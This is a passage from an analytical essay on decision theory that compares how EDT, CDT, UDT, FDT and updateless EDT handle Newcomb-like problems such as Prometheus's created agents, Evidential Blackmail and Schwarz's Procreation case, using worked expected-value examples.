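Treutlein also applied Nesov's reasoning to an accident, in an example from Nate Soares. An agent chooses between a red box and a green one, and always takes the red one unless gamma rays have struck the agent. Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar case, in which an agent is almost certain to take a worse option and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. If the agent learned that it had taken the best option, it would pay a significant sum to be reset. EDT may therefore recommend the worse option. They call the correlation between taking the best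 option and being hit by cosmic rays spurious, because it concerns what could make the agent take that option, not what would happen if the agent chose it.

The case comes without figures, but a simple example shows how it works. Suppose the green box holds $1,000 and the red box $900. Rays strike one agent in a million, always make it take the green box, and do $500 worth of damage to it. If undamaged agents never take the green box, any agent that takes it must have been struck. An EDT agent therefore values green at $1,000 minus $500, or $500, and takes red for $900.

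Only the agent's own expectations support this choice. If undamaged agents took the green box once in a hundred times, only about one in 10,000 agents that took it would have been struck, and the expected damage would be five cents. EDT would then recommend green. EDT therefore recommends red to an agent that starts out sure it will take red, but green to one that starts out less sure.

Treutlein thought that a UDT agent using Nesov's argument would also take the red box. UDT agents that choose green are apparently "eliminated" from worlds without gamma rays, or so he had to assume without further facts. In another discussion he described the mechanism more fully. A program checks for cosmic rays and, if it finds any, changes the agent's decision algorithm to one that takes the green box. On that description nothing eliminates anyone from the worlds without rays, because the program leaves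 the agent alone there:

| | No rays | Rays |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's algorithm chooses red | It gets $900 | Altered agent takes green and ends up with $500 |
| The agent's algorithm chooses green | It gets $1,000 | Agent takes green and ends up with $500 |

The UDT agent should take the green box. The rays ensure that the agent takes green when they strike, but nothing ensures that it takes red when they don't. Omega, by contrast, ensures one act after heads and the other after tails. Treutlein's verdict would be correct only if something also prevented algorithms that choose green from running in the worlds without rays.

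### Pruss's proposal for gene cases

Someone who wants to smoke and to take the green box could also start from CDT. In *An odd decision theory*, Alexander Pruss (2025) considers a gene that causes a horrible death and makes people likely to choose one of two flavours of ice cream. EDT recommends the other flavour, which Pruss calls silly because the choice has no effect on the gene. He is also dissatisfied with CDT because of a second case, in which carriers enjoy flavour A and dislike flavour B, while for everyone else it is the reverse. The agent has a 75% chance of being a carrier, so CDT recommends A. But if the agent chose B, it would conclude that it probably lacked the gene and be glad of its choice. Pruss therefore suggests that an option is permissible if CDT permits it once the agent has updated on having chosen it, which makes both flavours permissible.

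Two days later, Pruss (2025), in *More decision theory stuff*, tried a version that ranks the options. A nearly perfect predictor has put $100 in whichever of two boxes it expected the agent to take. The agent thinks it 75% likely that it will take box A, which costs $10 to open, while box B is free. CDT values A at about $65 and B at about $25, so it pays the fee. To Pruss this seems wrong, since the agent will almost certainly find the $100 in whichever box it takes. For two options X and Y, he lets e<sub>X</sub>(Y) be the causal expected value of Y to an agent that has learned that it chose X, and defines:

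> d(X) = e<sub>X</sub>(X) − e<sub>X</sub>(Y)

The agent should choose the option with the higher d. Box B scores about $100 and box A about $90, so the agent should take B. Smoking has a positive score and refraining a negative one. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing scores $1,000 and one-boxing −$1,000.

Two-boxing and one-boxing have the same scores in Coin Flip Creation. With the figures above, the green box scores $100 and the red box −$100. Pruss's rule therefore gives the popular answers about genes and accidents, but it treats predictors the same way, so anyone who wants to smoke and still one-box in Newcomb's problem can't use it. Pruss was not satisfied with the rule. He called it gerrymandered and didn't know how to extend it to more than two options. He later found that a philosopher named Barnett had already proposed an equivalent rule called "graded ratifiability".

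### Does UDT become updateless EDT?

Treutlein conjectured from these cases that if a UDT agent considers how likely each choice makes it to be instantiated in each world, it may end up choosing by conditional probabilities, as EDT does. UDT would then be equivalent to updateless EDT, at least in these cases and possibly in all. An updateless EDT agent picks the policy that would be the best news according to the probabilities it had before observing anything. Treutlein said this equivalence would be a relief, because updateless EDT seemed easier to formalise. It appears to need only conditional probabilities, whereas FDT and UDT need an account of what would be true if a fixed program had a different output.

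Being updateless would spare EDT some of its worst results. In Soares and Fallenstein's Evidential Blackmail, an investing agent faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million on request. The researcher asks for the money only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. An EDT agent that receives the request pays, because paying means that there is no scandal. They argue that Eells's tickle defence doesn't help here. But the prior gives a different answer:

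> Policy of paying: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million expected loss
>
> Policy of refusing: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million expected loss

An updateless EDT agent refuses. It also does better than an ordinary EDT agent in a case with no predictor, from *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024). John's captors have flipped a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red 90% of the time after tails and 10% of the time after heads, and green otherwise. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red as well, and he then forgets the round. If he doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he does, the light may be one he rigged, so it is weaker evidence of tails and the chance is lower. An ordinary EDT agent therefore pays, though CDT and FDT agents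 don't. This calculation relies on a disputed view about how to update when one may have lost memories. Under the prior, however, the chance of torture is one half whether or not he pays, so an updateless EDT agent doesn't pay.

The conjecture itself can be put as a comparison of two formulas. Let I(w, π) again be 1 if an agent with policy π stands before the boxes in world w and 0 if not. Nesov's version of UDT weights each world by P(w) × I(w, π). Updateless EDT weights it by the probability of the world given the policy, which is:

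> P(w | π) = P(w) × I(w, π) / Σ P(v) × I(v, π), summed over all worlds v

This is Nesov's weight divided by the chance that an agent with that policy gets to play. In Coin Flip Creation that chance is one half for both acts, so an egoistic agent one-boxes under either theory.

The two theories disagree when the agent's chance of playing depends on its policy, as it does when Omega reveals the result of the coin flip. Nesov's agent then does what the flip determined, while an updateless EDT agent one-boxes after either result. The theories also disagree about an altruistic agent in a single world, which is indifferent under Nesov's version and one-boxes under updateless EDT. So they are equivalent in only some of the cases Treutlein discussed.

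Updateless EDT isn't clearly easy to formalise either. *conditioning on conditionals* describes the difficulty for an agent that chooses a single act rather than a whole policy. The agent wants to ignore what it has observed, but it also has to condition on taking a certain act given that observation, and it isn't obvious how to interpret this conditional. The post argues for one interpretation.

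*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* is more favorable to Treutlein's view. It claims that if an agent's expectations about what an act would lead to differ from its expectations conditional on the act, someone can offer the agent a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The post concludes that EDT evaluates acts correctly and that no separate theory of counterfactuals is needed, but it still counts Troll Bridge as a serious problem for EDT.

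## Agents who exist only because of a predicted choice

A predictor that decides whom to create, or whom to admit to a game, responds to what an agent's algorithm recommends. If it reasons accurately about the agent's choice, that choice determines whether the agent is created or admitted, and nobody has to work out how a coin flip affected the agent's program. An ordinary gene doesn't respond to the algorithm, so an agent can't keep itself out of the worlds where it carries the gene by refusing to smoke. The remaining dispute is whether an agent that already knows it has been created or admitted should take into account that this depended on its choice.

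### A game that turns one-boxers away

The mildest case is a miserly Omega who rarely lets one-boxers play Newcomb's problem. In the original version, Omega admits every two-boxer but only 0.01% of one-boxers. If Omega also predicts perfectly, a policy of one-boxing is worth $100 on average, and a policy of two-boxing is worth $1,000. One-boxing is the better policy only if Omega admits more than 0.1% of one-boxers.

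Suppose 10,000 one-boxers and 10,000 two-boxers apply. Omega admits one one-boxer, who receives $1,000,000, and all the two-boxers, who receive $1,000 each. Among the players, one-boxing pays a thousand times as much as two-boxing. A UDT agent also counts the 9,999 one-boxers who were turned away and received nothing, so one-boxing averages $100 per applicant and two-boxing averages $1,000. The agent therefore takes both boxes, although it accepts that the contents of the opaque box depend on its output.

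The UDT answer is fairly easy to accept here because a rejected applicant ends up with nothing. Under the formula given earlier, updateless EDT divides by the chance of getting to play, so it compares $1,000,000 with $1,000. That division is hard to justify when the person Omega turned away still exists and has $1,000 less than a two-boxer.

### Prometheus

*You're in Newcomb's Box* (HonoreDB, 2011) describes a case in which people are created only if they are predicted to make a particular choice. Omega shows the agent two boxes, A and B, each containing $100. The agent may take both or only B, and there are no other consequences. Omega then reveals that a god called Prometheus created the agent. Prometheus had a large set of blueprints for human embryos and guessed what each embryo would grow up to do in this situation. He created people from the blueprints he expected to lead to taking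 only B and filed the others away. His guesses were very good but not perfect.

The agent knows that it exists and what both boxes contain. Taking both yields $200 and taking only B yields $100. The choice can't affect or reveal anything else that matters, so EDT and CDT agents take both boxes. This makes the problem a cleaner test of updateless reasoning than Coin Flip Creation, where EDT recommends one-boxing for reasons other than updatelessness.

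A UDT agent also counts the worlds in which Prometheus filed its blueprint away. Suppose he guesses right 99% of the time, and let V be the value in dollars that the agent puts on its life, compared with never having existed:

> Only B: 0.99 × (V + $100)
>
> Both boxes: 0.01 × (V + $200)

If V is $1,000,000, taking only B is worth $990,099 and taking both is worth $10,002. The agent leaves $100 behind because an algorithm that took it would probably never have been given a body.

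A commenter on *You're in Newcomb's Box* applied UDT and got the opposite result. The commenter added up the payoffs of all the copies of the agent that face the decision. Copies that Prometheus never created don't face it, so every copy that does gains $100 by taking both boxes. The commenter later suspected a mistake, and the mistake is that the calculation holds the set of copies fixed, although which copies exist depends on the policy. In the notation used for Coin Flip Creation, it leaves out the factor I(w, π), which indicates whether an agent with policy π is present in world w. If Prometheus modelled the agent's reasoning, then Nesov's point applies here, and the algorithm's output determines which worlds it has a life in.

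Prometheus may have made his predictions differently, though. Another commenter noted that if he relied on genes or other hard-wired features that the agent's reasoning doesn't control, the case is a Smoking Lesion problem and the agent should take both boxes. If he ran a conscious simulation of each blueprint, the agent might be one of the simulations and could then have a selfish reason to take only B, as it could when Omega's inspection was a simulation.

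### What existing is worth

HonoreDB observed that some people would hate to stop existing but wouldn't mind never having existed. This attitude can enter the calculation in two ways, which lead to opposite choices. One is to set V, the value of a life beyond what the agent gets from the boxes, to zero. Taking only B is still better, at $99 to $2, because only an agent that exists can collect any money. Taking both becomes better only if V falls below about −$99, which would mean the agent thinks never existing is preferable to the life it has.

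The attitude could instead mean that worlds without the agent don't count. The agent then averages only over the worlds that contain it, compares $100 with $200, and takes both boxes. HonoreDB rejected this view and assigned a higher value to the universe if it contained HonoreDB.

Agents that care about everyone also disagree. According to one commenter, total utilitarians should take only B and average utilitarians should take both. The total utilitarian wants the additional life, whereas the average utilitarian sees no loss in an unused blueprint if the life would have been about as good as everyone else's. Another commenter thought that an impartial agent wouldn't mind never having existed, since someone else would presumably be alive and happy instead. The problem doesn't mention substitutes, but suppose that for every blueprint he rejects, Prometheus creates somebody else with an equally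 good life, who takes only B:

> Only B: V + $100
>
> Both boxes: 0.01 × (V + $200) + 0.99 × (V + $100) = V + $101

An impartial agent should then take both boxes, by a margin of $1. In Coin Flip Creation, the altruist was indifferent because the two players received the same total either way, but here $100 is wasted whenever someone leaves box A behind.

### Self-mutilation and demanding parents

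Giving up $100 is a small loss compared with a life. In the comments, Aris Katsaris asked whether people who take one box would also choose horrible self-mutilation over $1,000,000 if Prometheus had created only those he expected to make that choice. Katsaris would take the money. If Prometheus is right 99.99% of the time, about 10,000 people will mutilate themselves for each one who doesn't, but Katsaris already knew that he wouldn't.

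Suppose that an undamaged life is worth $1,000,000 to the agent and that mutilation reduces this to $100,000. By the prior:

> Mutilation: 0.9999 × $100,000 = $99,990
>
> Money: 0.0001 × ($1,000,000 + $1,000,000) = $200

A UDT agent with these values mutilates itself, although it knows that it already exists and that the mutilation leaves it $1,900,000 worse off. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* similarly argues that FDT can't be right about rational action if it tells people to cut off their legs for no reason. A UDT agent would say it does have a reason, but it can't point to anyone in its world who will benefit.

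Katsaris also imagined a mother who had a child only because she was 99.9% certain that it would support the Boston Celtics. It seems absurd that the child should support them to secure its own existence, especially if it has come to hate both her and the team. HonoreDB accepted that parents made better examples than evolution, which the post had used, and added that the argument suggested a "marvelous hack" for making an AI that wants to fulfil its creators' intentions.

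An updateless agent wouldn't necessarily submit to every creator. One commenter argued that people would do better collectively by refusing such demands, because this would deter parents from making them. Suppose that parents who expected every possible child to refuse would still have one with probability d. With the values above, and no prize for refusing, obeying is worth about $100,000 and refusing is worth d × $1,000,000, so refusing is better if d is above about 10%. The agent therefore has to judge whether its creator would respond to a policy of refusal, just as the player had to tell a rock marked "$9" from an opponent who was reasoning about the player. Prometheus, as HonoreDB describes him, is like the rock, because he files away the blueprint of every agent he expects to refuse, however many there are.

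### Evolution as the creator

HonoreDB's own example was meant to show that everyone already faces a problem like this, with evolution in place of Prometheus. A one-boxer in Newcomb's problem is willing to say that the box is full because they aren't going to take the other one. HonoreDB argued that, in the same sense, a person exists because they are going to have lots of children. On this argument, one-boxers should try to have more descendants, even if that means compromising their morals somewhat, and should weigh a lower chance of having existed against everything else they value. HonoreDB found this conclusion repugnant and asked readers to refute it.

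Many of them replied that evolution doesn't model anyone. People exist because their ancestors reproduced, and remaining childless doesn't make it less likely that one's parents had a child. HonoreDB answered that a predictor needn't have a mind. Omega could find the past player who most resembled the agent and fill the box only if that player had one-boxed, and it would still seem right to take one box. A commenter calculated that if the agent and its nearest match agree 95% of the time, the odds are the same as with a predictor that is 95% accurate. But in the evolutionary case the agent already knows what its parents did, so the commenter saw nothing for its choice to influence.

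A UDT agent would reject that last step, because it would equally justify taking both boxes in the version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can see the million. A better reason for ignoring evolution is that the agent's ancestors weren't running its algorithm. Another commenter said that a person might have some influence over past evolution if they act on considerations simple enough for their ancestors to have acted on too. But those ancestors never decided how many children to have by thinking about Newcomb's problem. Even if the agent's existence had a one-in-a-million chance of depending on the same reasoning, and existence were worth $1,000,000, the argument would justify giving up only $1.

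Readers also described worlds in which HonoreDB's reasoning would work. One was a planet where conditions stay almost the same for an immense number of generations and no generation can leave a message for the next, so each presumably has the same thoughts as the last. In another, many generations on Earth accept the argument by mistake, which might give their descendants a good reason to accept it.

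A separate reply compares evolution to the Smoking Lesion problem. Acting virtuously against one's evolved drives corresponds to smoking. Having genes that encourage such virtue corresponds to having the lesion, since those genes make one's birth less likely. Under any theory that recommends both smoking and one-boxing, a person can therefore ignore what evolution favors. One objection was that whether genes get passed on depends on a person's final decision, as the money does in Newcomb's problem, and not just on an urge. The answer was that this is true of the genes a person passes to their children but not of the genes they inherited.

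### Procreation

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz constructed a case called Procreation, in which the agent's ancestor followed the same decision theory, a link that evolution lacks. Someone is deciding whether to have children. They know that children would make them miserable, but they would rather exist miserably than not exist. They have reason to believe that their father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a significant probability that they wouldn't exist. So an FDT agent has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent takes its existence for granted, has no children and is happy. Schwarz uses the case to dispute the claim that FDT agents do better.

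In *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn, who rejected Coin Flip Creation as a decision problem, values a life without children at $1,000,000 and a life with them at $100,000. The father's choice matches the agent's 99% of the time. Under FDT, having children therefore has an expected value of $99,000 and having none $10,000. A CDT agent whose father had children regardless gets $1,000,000, which is $901,000 more than the $99,000 under FDT, not $990,000 more as the post states.

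Heighn objects that the two agents face different problems, because only the FDT agent's existence depends on what its theory recommends. If the father had followed CDT, an FDT agent could safely have no children. Heighn therefore proposes Procreation*, in which the father followed the same decision procedure as the agent. In this version FDT agents are miserable, but CDT agents almost certainly never exist. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* replies that in a world rigged against rational people, rationality sometimes won't be an advantage.

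Heighn's version makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't settle which of these two rows an agent should use:

| Procreation* | Have children | Have none |
|---|---|---|
| By the prior | $99,000 | $10,000 |
| Given that the agent exists | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |

A commenter on *Defending Functional Decision Theory* objected to the claim that FDT wins, because the agent already exists. The agent would prefer the first row only if it cared about how many branches of the world it exists in, which is arguably just a matter of preference. Heighn replied that the decision procedure runs first in the father and only then, perhaps, in the child. If the child exists, the father had children, so the child necessarily will too. Heighn admits that this makes it "not much of a decision problem anymore". But at 99% the link is imperfect, so an agent can find that it exists and still have no children,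 and such an agent does better than anyone else in the problem.

Other critics think the story is incoherent. If every ancestor had children only to secure his own existence, the line could never have begun, because a founder whose existence was already secure would have had no such reason. Suppose n generations face the choice without knowing their place in the line, and the founder exists whatever they decide. If their shared algorithm recommends having children, there will be n lives worth $100,000 each; otherwise there will be only the founder's, worth $1,000,000. An agent that counts all these lives as its own should choose to have children only if the line is longer than ten generations. A father who knew he was the founder would have been in a different position from his child, so their choices needn't have matched.

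Schwarz answered that he had written only that the agent has *reason to believe* its father faced the same choice. That avoids a paradox but also weakens the case against FDT. Let c be the agent's confidence that there is a 99% link between its father's choice and its own, and suppose that its existence is secure without that link. Having children gains $89,000 if the link holds and loses $900,000 if it doesn't. FDT recommends children only if c is above 91%, and ordinary beliefs about a father's reasoning rarely justify that much confidence.

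### Insurance that comes too late

Defenders of UDT often argue that its agents do only what anyone would have committed to doing in advance. Even Schwarz, who takes both boxes, agrees in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that someone who can bind themselves to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. The argument does not extend to agents who exist only because of a predicted choice, since they could not have bound themselves before they existed.

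Armstrong (2017) bases an objection on this in *Acausal trade*. A CDT agent that expects to meet predictors can profit by rewriting itself early, but an agent that comes into existence with its life already secured can never profit by paying for that life, so "never-existence insurance always arrives too late". Armstrong likewise thinks that someone who first considers Counterfactual Mugging when Omega announces tails would not profit by paying. He allows exceptions for agents that might be simulations and for agents that care what happens in worlds where they never existed. The second exception could apply to HonoreDB, who would pay something for the universe to contain HonoreDB.

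*Two Types of Updatelessness* separates problems in which being updateless benefits the deciding agent itself, such as Agent Simulates Predictor, from those in which it benefits other possible selves, such as Counterfactual Mugging. Prometheus and Procreation* belong with Counterfactual Mugging, because an agent that knows it exists gives something up and gets nothing back. Updatelessness is harder to justify in these two problems than in Counterfactual Mugging, where an agent's refusal to pay means that its other self misses out on $10,000 when the coin lands heads. If Prometheus files a blueprint away, the agent is never created and so loses nothing, whereas the applicants rejected by the miserly Omega exist and go without the money.

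One way to limit the damage is to care less about worlds that don't contain the agent, without ignoring them completely, as a contributor to LessWrong has suggested. Suppose an agent gives weight λ to the value of an act by the prior and weight 1 − λ to its value once the agent knows that it exists. With the figures used above, and V at $1,000,000 for Prometheus, it does what its creator or father's example requires only if λ is high enough:

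| | Loss, given that the agent exists | Gain by the prior | Weight λ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus's boxes | $100 | $980,097 | 0.01% |
| Procreation* | $900,000 | $89,000 | 91% |
| Self-mutilation | $1,900,000 | $99,790 | 95% |

An agent with λ set to one half would leave Prometheus's $100 in the box, stay childless and refuse to mutilate itself. Many people would probably find these choices reasonable. But UDT's formula sets λ to 1, and an agent that lowered it just to avoid having children and mutilating itself would be using its intuitions about these cases to correct the theory.
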